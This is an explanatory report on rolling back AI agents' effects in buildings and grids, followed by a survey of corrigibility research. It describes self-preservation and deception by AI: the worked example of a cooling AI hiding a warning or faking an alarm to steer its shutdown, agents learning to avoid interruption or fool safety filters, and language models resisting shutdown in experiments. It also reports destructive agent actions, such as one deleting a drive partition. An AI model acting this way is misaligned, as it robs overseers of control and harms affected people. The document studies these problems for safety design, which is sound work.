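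Restoring the old settings does not undo the physical effects of an AI's decision. Suppose the AI left an office without cooling for four hours. Reloading the old setpoint takes a second, but the air, walls and furniture are still warm, and some occupants have opened the windows. On a hot day, somebody has to close them before the setpoint is restored, or the chillers will lose cool air to the street. Similarly, if a bad timing plan has pushed drivers onto a side street, restoring the old plan gives a long green light to a half-empty main road while drivers queue on the side street.

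Even software rollback needs something to restore from. Wang and colleagues describe how Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Designers therefore have to provide for reversal before the system acts. In a building, this can be as simple as logging the old setpoint before writing a new one.

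### Sagas and compensating actions

Database designers faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. A database normally locks the data that a transaction uses until the transaction finishes, so that it can cancel the transaction and all its effects. A transaction that lasted for hours would block any others that needed the same data. In *Sagas* (1987), the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting long transactions into short steps that take effect immediately. Each step has a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets the step because the step itself cannot be reversed.

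If the steps are T₁ to Tₙ and their compensating actions are C₁ to Cₙ, the system guarantees one of two sequences:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ  or  T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

Either the whole saga finishes, or it stops after step *j* and the compensating actions run in reverse order.

Suppose a flight has 100 free seats. A saga books one, leaving 99, and then another customer books one, leaving 98. If the saga fails, restoring the saved value of 100 would erase the other customer's booking from the count. The compensating action instead adds one seat to the current count, which correctly gives 99.

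An AI agent's plan for a building can have the same structure. Suppose the agent cools the building early on a hot day (T₁), promises the utility a 200-kilowatt cut in demand at 5 p.m. (T₂), and switches the building to its battery at that time (T₃). If the battery fails to start, the agent withdraws the promise (C₂) and lets the building warm to its usual temperature (C₁). But it can't recover the electricity used for the early cooling, and the utility may have turned down another offer because it relied on the promise. The building ends up in an acceptable condition, though not the one it would have been in if the agent had done nothing.

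The method also assumes that every compensating action works. If the utility won't release the building from its commitment, the saga stops partway, and staff have to find another 200 kilowatts.

### Blocking an action and rolling it back

Two 2026 designs for supervising AI agents treat rollback as separate from blocking an action. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues that "allow" and "deny" are too few responses for software that takes actions. The architecture adds six more: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. Rollback applies to an effect that has already happened.

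In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) make the distinction more explicit. In their design, "deny" refuses an action, while "rollback" starts a recovery after the action has taken effect. Rolling back an action does not retroactively approve it. An engineer, not the agent, registers each type of action as reversible, compensable or irreversible, and rollback is available only for the first two.

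The paper's main example is an AI agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves a claim for $4,800, but a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200 before the payment goes out. The controller cancels the permission to pay and sends the claim to a senior reviewer. If the payment had already gone out, cancelling the permission would have no effect, and the insurer would have to recover the money. A utility could run the same check before disconnecting a feeder. If it approves the disconnection at noon for 2 p.m., and a customer on that feeder registers a ventilator at 1.30 p.m., the approval should lapse.

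Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases, in which 15 approvals became invalid after someone had given them. The controller held 14 of the actions before they took effect and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The team's script determined this split, so it doesn't predict how often a real controller would act in time. The cases are business workflows, where a refund can offset much of the harm. Two of the researchers work for a company in this field. The controller also can't catch an action that bypasses it, such as a command from a wall panel.

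### How rarely agents can reverse external effects

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on AI agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, but only 27, about 6 per cent, offer any form of rollback.

Those 27 combine three different operations. Suppose an agent shuts off the cooling on the third floor on Fridays because its memory wrongly records that the floor is empty then.

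- **Internal-state rollback** corrects the agent's memory.
- **Workflow rollback** compensates for a partly finished task, for example by restarting the fans if the agent has stopped them but not yet the pumps.
- **External-effect rollback** reverses what has already happened outside the agent, in this case by cooling a floor full of people.

Ding and colleagues judge that the last kind is even rarer, although it matters most because correcting the memory does not help the people on the third floor.

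The survey counts only research papers, so it may miss undo features that companies haven't published. But its explanation for the gap applies to products too. Nobody can undo the effects of a bad record unless the agent noted, each time it acted, which records it relied on. Without those notes, someone who corrects the Friday entry can't tell which past shutdowns it caused. Common tests for agents give developers little reason to add this logging. AppWorld and τ-bench, for example, check whether an agent's action was correct, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

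In 42 of the 695 failures that Wang and colleagues analysed, the people affected had no effective repair. In one, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it said it couldn't restore the member's place. That member had never dealt with the agent, and tenants and pedestrians have usually never dealt with the AI systems that control their buildings or traffic signals.

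### Technicians already on the road

In early 2018, an Australian telecommunications company put a bot in charge of handling faults on its network. The only report of what followed is the AI Incident Database's *A Lesson Worth $11 Million* (2020), which reproduces an article by someone who watched the project closely. The article doesn't name the company.

The bot first tried to fix each fault remotely. If that failed, it treated the fault as needing a visit and sent a technician. If neither option fitted, it passed the case to a person. Within weeks the company noticed that the bot was sending far too many technicians, often where a human operator would have decided differently. Fixed programmed checks could do all of this, so it is unclear whether a learned AI system made the decisions.

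Wang and colleagues describe the bot as continuing to dispatch technicians while staff tried to stop it. Stopping it would not have recalled the people and equipment already sent out. But the original article suggests that the bot didn't resist or ignore a stop command. The company had installed it so that either every fault went through it or none did. Without it, people would have had to handle every fault, and the company had already let those people go. The company kept the bot running and spent more than a year repairing it, at an alleged cost of about $11 million.

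The obvious compensating action for a mistaken dispatch was to phone the technician and cancel the visit, but this works only until the technician arrives. By then, the hours and fuel have been used, and another customer may have waited longer. Cancelling also requires someone who can tell which visits are unnecessary, and the company had dismissed many of the people who could. The job cuts therefore made it harder to stop the bot and to undo its decisions. If the company had been able to send only the unclear faults to its remaining staff, it could have reduced the damage without switching the bot off.

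### Why a grid can't simply be switched back on

A utility can disconnect a feeder with one command to one circuit breaker. Before reconnecting it, staff have to check that the original fault has gone and that no crew is working on the line.

If a whole region is dark, staff need a source of power to restart the grid. Most large power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. A few, often hydroelectric, can start from batteries or a diesel generator. Engineers call this a *black start*. Staff use such a station to energise a line to a larger station, start that station, and gradually build up an *electrical island*, a small grid that runs on its own.

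Power generation must always match consumption. On an island with only a few generators, reconnecting too many customers at once pulls the frequency down until the generators disconnect and the island loses power again. A common rule of thumb limits each addition to about 5 per cent of the running generating capacity, so an island with 100 megawatts (MW) running could add 5 MW of demand at a time. Before joining two islands, staff also have to match the islands' voltages, frequencies and cycle timing, because a mismatch can damage generators.

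Another difficulty is that customers draw more power when they are reconnected than they did before the cut. Fridges, air conditioners and electric heaters normally switch on and off at different times, so only some run at any moment. After several hours without power on a hot day, nearly every fridge and room is too warm, so the fridges and air conditioners start together. Engineers call this surge *cold load pickup*. Motors add a brief spike because they draw several times their normal current while starting.

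### A feeder that returns at twice its normal load

Suppose a feeder normally draws 5 MW. Lights, computers and similar equipment use half, and appliances with thermostats, each of which runs a third of the time, use the other half. If all the appliances run at once, they draw 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 MW, and the whole feeder draws 10 MW. If the feeder's limit is 8 MW, reconnecting everything at once would overload it and could make its protection disconnect it again.

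The utility therefore has to restore the feeder in parts. Let *f* be the share of customers it reconnects first. They draw 10*f* MW at the start, and this falls towards 5*f* as rooms and fridges cool and the appliances go back to running at different times. Assume that the excess shrinks exponentially with a time constant of 30 minutes. The remaining customers will draw 10(1 − *f*) MW when they return, so the utility has to wait until

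5*f*(1 + e^(−*t*/30)) + 10(1 − *f*) ≤ 8

Solving for the waiting time in minutes gives

*t* ≥ 30 ln(*f* / (*f* − 0.4))

| Customers reconnected first | Their load at the start | Wait before reconnecting the rest | Load of the rest on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 MW | 48 minutes | 5 MW |
| 60% | 6 MW | 33 minutes | 4 MW |
| 70% | 7 MW | 25 minutes | 3 MW |
| 80% | 8 MW | 21 minutes | 2 MW |

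Splitting the feeder in half is the slowest option in the table. Reconnecting 80 per cent first gets more customers back immediately and shortens the wait for the rest, but it takes the line to its limit, so 70 per cent is probably better. If the utility starts with 40 per cent or less, it can never add all the rest in one step.

The real waits would be longer, because the load stays near its peak until the first appliances catch up. The utility can divide a feeder only where it has switches. If a clinic is in the smaller part, restoring that part first may be worth the delay to everyone else.

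An AI's demand-saving programme can cause the same surge without a power cut. When Xcel locked about 22,000 thermostats in 2022, many homes grew warmer than their occupants wanted. If each air conditioner drew 3 kW and normally ran half the time in such heat, together they would normally draw about 33 MW on average. If the utility had released every lock at once and all the air conditioners had started, they would have drawn 66 MW. Releasing the locks in groups avoids this, but some customers then wait longer to regain control. Changing setpoints in thousands of homes therefore requires a restoration plan, even though the change is easy to undo in a single home.

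### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal shows that restoring power can take much longer than disconnecting it. Conventional protection equipment disconnected the generators and lines, and the investigators did not report any involvement of a learned AI system.

The collapse times below come from the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. The detailed restoration times come from ENTSO-E (2025), a preliminary account published eleven days after the blackout. All times are in Spanish local time, one hour ahead of Portugal.

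| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Near Granada, 355 MW of generation disconnects |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The system collapses completely |
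| 12:44 | A first line from France brings power back into Spain |
| 13:04 | The connection to Morocco is live again |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Two Portuguese power stations complete black starts after failed attempts |
| 18:36 | A first line from Spain brings power to Portugal |
| 00:22 | The Portuguese transmission grid is complete again |
| About 04:00 | The Spanish transmission grid is complete again |

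The collapse took 27 seconds from the first large disconnection, and rebuilding the Spanish transmission grid took about 15 and a half hours, roughly 2,000 times as long. Energising the transmission grid doesn't reconnect every home. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that it had restored 99.95 per cent of demand by 07:00.

The cause was excessive voltage. Many generators also help to hold the voltage down. When the voltage rose too far, protection equipment disconnected some of them, which raised the voltage further and caused more to disconnect. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but couldn't stop this, because it is meant for a shortage of generation.

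Part of the trouble came from an earlier correction that operators couldn't undo in time. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report, explains that power flows had swung twice in the preceding half hour. The voltage was sometimes low during the swings, so operators disconnected some shunt reactors, which are devices that lower voltage. They calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage. Minutes later they needed the reactors again, and staff had to switch them by hand. According to ENTSO-E, only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32.

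Staff could reverse the disconnection of the reactors by switching them back on, but this took too long to help the grid. The panel recommends switching the reactors automatically, which would remove a human decision that was too slow for the process.

Restoration was difficult for other reasons. Staff tried to build islands from black-start stations while also bringing in power from France and Morocco. Power Magazine reports that the attempts to build islands failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and that neighbouring areas had to re-energise those regions. Some stations had trouble starting, and phone systems failed at distribution companies and power stations. Uncontrollable solar output also upset the balance on small islands. An AI that restored a grid by reconnecting lines in reverse order could upset the balance in the same way, because a sunny district may add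 generation as well as demand.

The panel recommends realistic black-start tests every three years, joint training, and at least 24 hours of backup communications that don't rely on public networks. These measures would be equally useful after a blackout caused by an AI, since restoration requires the same stations, staff and phones whatever the cause.

Restoring the power also didn't undo the harm people had suffered during the blackout. The Wikipedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, a weaker source, attributes at least seven deaths in Spain to it. Three were members of one family who died of carbon monoxide poisoning, apparently from a faulty petrol generator in their home. They seem to have been harmed by a reasonable response to losing power.

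### Who has to reverse an agent's effects

Some recent guidance on AI agents treats reversal as part of interruptibility, alongside pausing, redirecting and stopping. It makes whoever controls the *execution environment* (the computers and connections through which the agent acts) responsible for stopping the agent and, where necessary, reversing its effects. That may be the organisation using the agent, the company providing the platform, or both.

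This is a sensible starting point because the party with access can usually act fastest. But whether that party can meet the duty depends on which of the four grades the effect falls into.

| Grade of effect | Can the party controlling the execution environment reverse it? | What it can do in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible at little cost | Usually | Restore the setpoint, provided that it kept a record |
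| Recoverable after delay and expense | Only with help | Start the restoration and arrange crews, power and communications |
| Only compensable | No | Limit further damage and replace the goods |
| Irreparable | No | Get help to the person and prevent further injuries |

Reconnecting a feeder takes more than access to the software. A cloud company whose platform runs the agent could send the command to close the breaker, but it can't inspect the line or send a repair crew. In the Iberian blackout, even Portugal's grid operator relied partly on a connection from Spain to restore power. The duty would work better if contracts named who provides each part of the restoration, especially when the platform company and the operator might each expect the other to do it.

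Reversing a group of an agent's actions all at once can also overload equipment. Google Cloud recommends "agent undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them as a single unit. This is useful for file changes, but if an agent had disconnected every section of the example feeder, undoing the bundle at once would put 10 MW on a line that can carry 8 MW. For physical equipment, each bundle needs its own restoration sequence, including waiting times.

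When medicine has spoiled, a duty to reverse the effect can only require compensating for it. The party responsible could send replacement insulin the same day, which may matter more to a patient than a later payment. A duty to reverse an injury or a death cannot be met, so the only useful duty in those cases is one that applies before the command runs.

The grade can also change while the operator is deciding what to do. Suppose a customer on a disconnected feeder has a ventilator with a four-hour battery. If the utility reconnects the line after three hours, the ventilator will still be running, but after five hours the customer may be dead. A utility that lists "disconnect feeder" as a recoverable action should therefore record how long it stays recoverable, and for whom.

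## Designing AI controllers that accept correction and avoid irreversible acts

Engineers can surround a controller with switches and monitors, but researchers have also tried to design the controller itself to accept correction and avoid irreversible acts. These are separate aims, because a controller that stops whenever staff tell it to may already have let a medicine store overheat.

### The corrigibility problem

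*Corrigibility* is the disposition of an AI system to accept correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who order it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) explain in *Corrigibility* why this is hard to build in. An AI that chooses actions to maximise a score will usually expect a higher score if it keeps running, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it has no survival instinct.

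They study an AI with a shutdown button and set five requirements for its scoring rule:

1. The AI shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It gains nothing by preventing the press.
3. It gains nothing by causing the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it does its normal job.

Requirement 3 is needed because an AI that scored very well for shutting down might deliberately cause harm to make staff press the button.

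The obvious design gives the AI one score for normal work and another for shutting down on command. Suppose an AI that runs a building's cooling scores 10 for an uninterrupted day and *c* for an obedient shutdown, and there is a 50 per cent chance that staff will press the button. By hiding a warning from them, at a cost of 1, the AI could cut that chance to 10 per cent. Its expected scores are

leave the warning visible: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* = 5 + 0.5*c*

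hide the warning: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c*

The AI gains by hiding the warning if *c* is below 7.75. If it could instead raise a false alarm, also with a penalty of 1, and increase the chance of a press to 90 per cent, it would gain by doing so if *c* were above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove the general form of both results. In their simple model, setting *c* equal to the score available without a press, which is 10 here, removes both incentives.

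The safe range from 7.75 to 10.25 exists only because the AI loses something by tampering. If that loss fell to 0.1, the range would shrink to between about 9.8 and 10.0. The value of a day's cooling also changes with the weather. On a hot day when cooling is worth 14, an AI with *c* still set at 10 would do better by hiding the warning.

Adding a penalty for deception doesn't solve the problem either, according to Soares and colleagues, because the AI would still gain from any trick that the definition of "deception" didn't cover. They compare this to adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a cooperative game between a person and an AI. According to Perez's summary, ruling out disobedience completely would require a penalty infinitely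 larger than any reward for the task, so the designer has to rank the stop command above every other objective. He adds that this works only if the surrounding equipment can cope with the sudden stop.

Most building controllers can't tamper with their own shutdown. In the Luo trial, for example, none of the settings the AI chose affected who could switch it off. The problem arises when an AI has enough freedom to consider interfering with its own shutdown, as a language-model agent with access to email and user permissions might. In controlled experiments, some leading language models have resisted shutdown.

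*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) judges that researchers have made little progress since 2015 on goals that are both useful and corrigible. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also calls the problem unsolved, but it takes seriously an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that training could help. He argues that if developers reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, corrigibility might become stable, because a slightly corrigible AI would help people correct its remaining faults. No result has yet settled whether training works this way.

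### Learning to avoid interruptions

An AI can also learn by trial and error to avoid interruption, without planning to. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions reduce the reward the robot gets from working outside, so it learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

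Something similar could happen in an office where staff take over from a learning controller whenever the lobby gets too warm. If those interruptions lower its reward, the controller may learn to keep the lobby cool but let the back offices overheat, since nobody checks them.

Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

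Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Sarsa: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new state, even if somebody then interrupts. Sarsa uses the action the system takes next, so when a person forces a poor action, the estimate for the previous step falls.

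Orseau and Armstrong give an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. One action earns a reward of 1 per step but leads to a state where people interrupt the agent. Another earns 0.9 per step and avoids that state. Without interruptions, their total values are 2 and 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the better action is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that counts interruptions as part of its task will choose the worse one. They also prove that Q-learning eventually behaves as if nobody will interrupt it again, while Sarsa doesn't. Sarsa gains this property if its update target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced.

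The proof requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible effects. Physical equipment can have such effects. If medicine spoils in a storeroom, for example, no command can restore it. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result without this requirement, but for an idealised agent that nobody could build.

The agent also has to keep trying every action, so the proof assumes a button that sometimes fails and becomes fully reliable only in the limit. Under one schedule proven sufficient, with its constant set to 1, a press at step *t* works with probability 1 − 1/ln *t*. After a million steps, or about nine and a half years for a controller on a five-minute cycle, the button would still fail about 7 per cent of the time. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable but slows the agent's exploration. No operator should accept an emergency stop this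 unreliable, so the result is more useful for choosing a learning algorithm than for designing a button.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any case where the equipment carries out a different action from the one the AI chose. Algorithms that simply search for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, can learn to avoid oversight by steering towards situations with fewer constraints or by shaping their commands to get past a filter. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned safety filter.

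An algorithm that ignores interruptions, planning as if its commands always take effect, won't learn to avoid damaging its own equipment and may keep relying on a valve that has stuck. Ali and colleagues' hotel controller does account for overrides in training, but whether it would learn to avoid them depends on how its algorithm calculates the value of the next step.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) examines a further complication that arises in networks of controllers. If an engineer repeatedly takes over one learning traffic signal, neighbouring signals may adapt to the traffic the engineer produces, even if the first signal ignores the interruptions in its own learning. The paper proposes letting the controllers detect interruptions and leave those periods out of their training data.

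A buyer can avoid most of this problem by freezing the policy before installation, since a controller that no longer learns can't learn to avoid its operator. However, it also can't adapt when the building changes. The choice of algorithm still matters for a system that retrains daily, like the one in the Luo trial.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Orseau and Armstrong's result is about what an agent learns from interruptions. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about agents that already have preferences and can plan ahead. A "preference" here is just a ranking that predicts which action the agent will choose.

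In the simplest case, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. One theorem shows that an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. The theorem relies on assumptions that look modest. The agent must have consistent preferences, think one step ahead, favour a higher chance of a better outcome, and care about tampering with the button only because of the results.

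Another theorem shows that useful agents will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts when runs are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent always either prefers one outcome in a pair or is exactly indifferent between the two, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other and so has a reason to tamper with the button.

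The remaining theorem is about patient agents, which give up some reward now for a larger reward later. In some cases, such an agent will also give up reward now to control whether the button is pressed later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. This is a problem because controllers benefit from patience. For example, a cooling controller has to use energy in the morning to prepare for a hot afternoon.

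Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the mathematics but challenges the assumption that the agent doesn't care about tampering. His dog would like to eat something disgusting from the pavement, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once somebody asks. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing would do harm. Thornley replies that training an aversion to tampering is risky, because nobody could be confident that the aversion was strong and general enough.

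Thorstad argues against the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe because people couldn't shut it down. His point that a shutdown request is evidence of danger is strongest in that case and weaker for a building. A caretaker who switches off the chillers may only want to replace a filter, and an AI that obeyed only when it inferred danger might keep the chillers running. An AI controlling routine equipment needs to stop without first having to agree with the reason.

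Thornley (2025) uses the theorems as a design guide. A shutdownable agent has to violate at least one of their conditions, and he proposes dropping the requirement that it rank every pair of outcomes. The agent would have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, so it would have no reason to give anything up for a longer run. Thorstad describes a 2026 test in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in small simulated grids. The agents came close to the best possible score for each length of run and chose between lengths almost at random.

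Thorstad objects that this sacrifices performance. In one example, an agent can extend its run from two steps to five by moving onto a button, which lets it collect more coins. An ordinary agent always extends the run, while the new kind does so only half the time, however many coins it misses. For a cooling controller this loss is probably small, because the operator decides how long the controller runs and it has no legitimate reason to extend that time. It is less clear whether an agent trained in a coin-collecting grid would behave the same way with real equipment.

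### When an AI should ask before disconnecting a feeder

Another approach is to give the AI a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider an AI that aims to do what is best for a person but isn't certain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose an AI could disconnect a feeder because its sensors suggest a damaged line. With probability 0.7 the line really is damaged, and disconnecting it is worth +10. With probability 0.3 the sensor is wrong, and customers lose power for nothing, which is worth −20. Then

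acting immediately: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

deferring to a perfect overseer: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The overseer adds 6 by blocking the bad disconnections. If the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability ε in either case, deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − ε) + 0.3 × (−20) × ε = 7 − 13ε

This is more than 1 as long as ε is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so it is worth asking even someone who is only slightly better than a coin toss, if asking carries no penalty.

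The value of deferring also depends on the kind of errors the overseer makes. If the overseer approves everything, deferring is worth exactly 1, the same as acting immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β = 10 in their formula, that person would approve about 73 per cent of the good disconnections and 12 per cent of the bad ones, which makes deferring worth about 4.4.

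The result also depends on how sure the AI is. If it puts the probability that the line is damaged at 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε. Deferring is then better only if the overseer errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. If the AI's confidence is mistaken, it will bypass a good overseer in the cases where it needs one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when the person isn't fully rational, the AI leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

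Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an AI is most useful when its uncertainty matches the real uncertainty. An AI made very uncertain about everything would ask about every valve or choose badly. A grid operator can test the match by checking whether about 70 per cent of the lines that the AI rates 70 per cent likely to be damaged are in fact damaged.

In the game, the person's decision is the AI's only new source of information. If the AI could learn more from another sensor, it might do better by disabling the switch, reading the sensor and then deciding for itself, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), each side can know things that the other doesn't. For example, a dispatcher may have spoken to the repair crew, while the AI has read the latest voltages. Giving either side more information can then make the AI defer more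 or less, so adding a dashboard for the dispatcher wouldn't necessarily make it defer more.

### What waiting costs

The original game also treats waiting as free. If the delay costs *d*, deferring is better than acting immediately when

7 − 13ε − *d* > 1, or *d* < 6 − 13ε

The last column below assumes that each minute of waiting costs 0.5.

| Overseer's error rate | Highest delay cost worth paying | Longest wait worth accepting |
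|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 12 minutes |
| 10% | 4.7 | 9.4 minutes |
| 20% | 3.4 | 6.8 minutes |
| 30% | 2.1 | 4.2 minutes |
| 40% | 0.8 | 1.6 minutes |

People also make more mistakes when they hurry. Suppose a dispatcher errs 30 per cent of the time after two minutes, 10 per cent after six and 5 per cent after twelve. Deferring is then worth 2.1, 2.7 and 0.35. Six minutes is best, and if review takes twelve minutes, the AI would do better to act without asking. A rule that requires "thorough human review" of every disconnection could therefore be worse than no review.

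The harm from waiting for an answer does not always grow at a fixed rate. A damaged power line may cause no harm for ten minutes and then start a fire. In such cases, the AI needs a deadline for the answer and a safe action to take if none arrives.

### The value of keeping options open

Economists found a similar reason to wait in decisions that involve no overseer. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area that could not be restored. If people will learn more about its value in future, there is an extra reason not to develop it now, because doing so would prevent them from acting on what they learn. Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose irreversible projects too often.

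In the feeder example, suppose a second sensor will soon show whether the line is damaged. Waiting for the reading and then deciding is worth 7, before subtracting any losses from the delay. Waiting without learning anything is worth only 1, since the AI would face the same gamble later. The difference of 6 is the value of keeping the option open. It equals the value of the perfect overseer because the sensor and the overseer provide the same information.

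If staff can quickly reverse a wrong disconnection, the harm from it falls from 20 to 3, and acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.1. Waiting is worth 7 − *d*, so it is better only if the harm from delay, *d*, is less than 0.9, compared with 6 when the disconnection was hard to reverse. An AI can therefore reasonably change office setpoints without asking but wait for confirmation before a disconnection that could harm someone, even if it is equally confident about both.

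### Penalising irreversible effects

An AI can apply this reasoning only if it can tell which acts are hard to reverse. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, treats interruptibility and side effects as separate problems. Three methods from the following years were designed to make a reinforcement-learning agent cautious about side effects.

**Relative reachability.** Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty for making other states harder to reach:

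penalty = (1/*N*) Σ max(0, *R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*x*, *s*))

The sum covers all *N* possible states *s*. *R* measures how easily the agent can reach *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The current state is *x*, and the baseline *b* is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing.

Their experiments showed that an agent's behaviour depends heavily on the baseline used to calculate its penalty. In one simulated world, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. If the penalty compared the result with a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent had an incentive to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removed this incentive.

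**Attainable utility preservation (AUP).** Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*Q*ᵢ is the future reward available for auxiliary goal *i*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent subtracts λ × penalty / scale from its normal reward, where the scale is the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

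Suppose a building AI can reduce demand at noon by raising the office setpoint, for a reward of 3, or by using up its stored ice, for a reward of 5. It has two auxiliary goals, keeping the offices comfortable and being able to cut demand at 5 p.m., and λ is 10.

| Action | Comfort goal | 5 p.m. goal | Penalty | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise the setpoint | 9 | 10 | 1 | 3 − 10 × 1/20 = 2.5 |
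| Use the ice | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 − 10 × 8/20 = 1 |

Without the penalty, the AI would use the ice. With it, the AI raises the setpoint and keeps the ice for later.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary goals. In one world, a switch would stop the agent before it reached its target unless the agent disabled the switch first. The AUP agent left the switch alone. A 2020 follow-up used larger worlds based on the Game of Life, a simulation of spreading cell patterns. The agent, given a single auxiliary goal, completed its tasks and avoided many side effects.

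**Reversibility-aware reinforcement learning.** In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) estimate reversibility from recorded experience. They train a network to judge which of two observations came first. If the order is always easy to tell, as with an intact vase and a broken one, the change between them is probably irreversible. The agent can then avoid such changes or reject the actions that cause them. This helped in Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

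These experiments used simulated worlds in which the agent could observe what mattered, but a building controller may not be able to. If a medicine store overheats one night and then cools, its temperature record makes the change look reversible because it doesn't show that the insulin has spoiled. AUP would also miss this damage if none of its auxiliary goals depended on the state of the medicine.

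An engineer can avoid this problem by labelling each type of action, as in the design by Bhadane and colleagues. This seems the better starting point for buildings and grids, because a pharmacist can tell the engineer what heat does to insulin. The labels need to include the location. A learned estimate could then flag actions that the engineer forgot to label.

### When doing nothing is irreversible

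Advice to wait or do as little as possible is unsafe when serious harm can happen in the meantime, such as when a grid needs to shed load within seconds.

AUP can lead to the wrong choice here. Suppose that if the AI does nothing, the grid collapses and only 2 points remain available for each of two auxiliary goals, while disconnecting a feeder would preserve 9 for each. Disconnecting changes the total by 14, so with λ at 10 the deduction is 10 × 14/4 = 35. If saving the grid earns a reward of 10, the deduction exceeds the reward and the AI will let the grid collapse.

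Relative reachability counts only losses, so it avoids penalising the rescue. But disabling an off switch increases what the agent can do, so a penalty that ignores gains won't discourage it. A better fix for a grid is to change the baseline and compare the AI's proposal with what the existing load-shedding relays would do, since nobody plans to respond to falling frequency by doing nothing.

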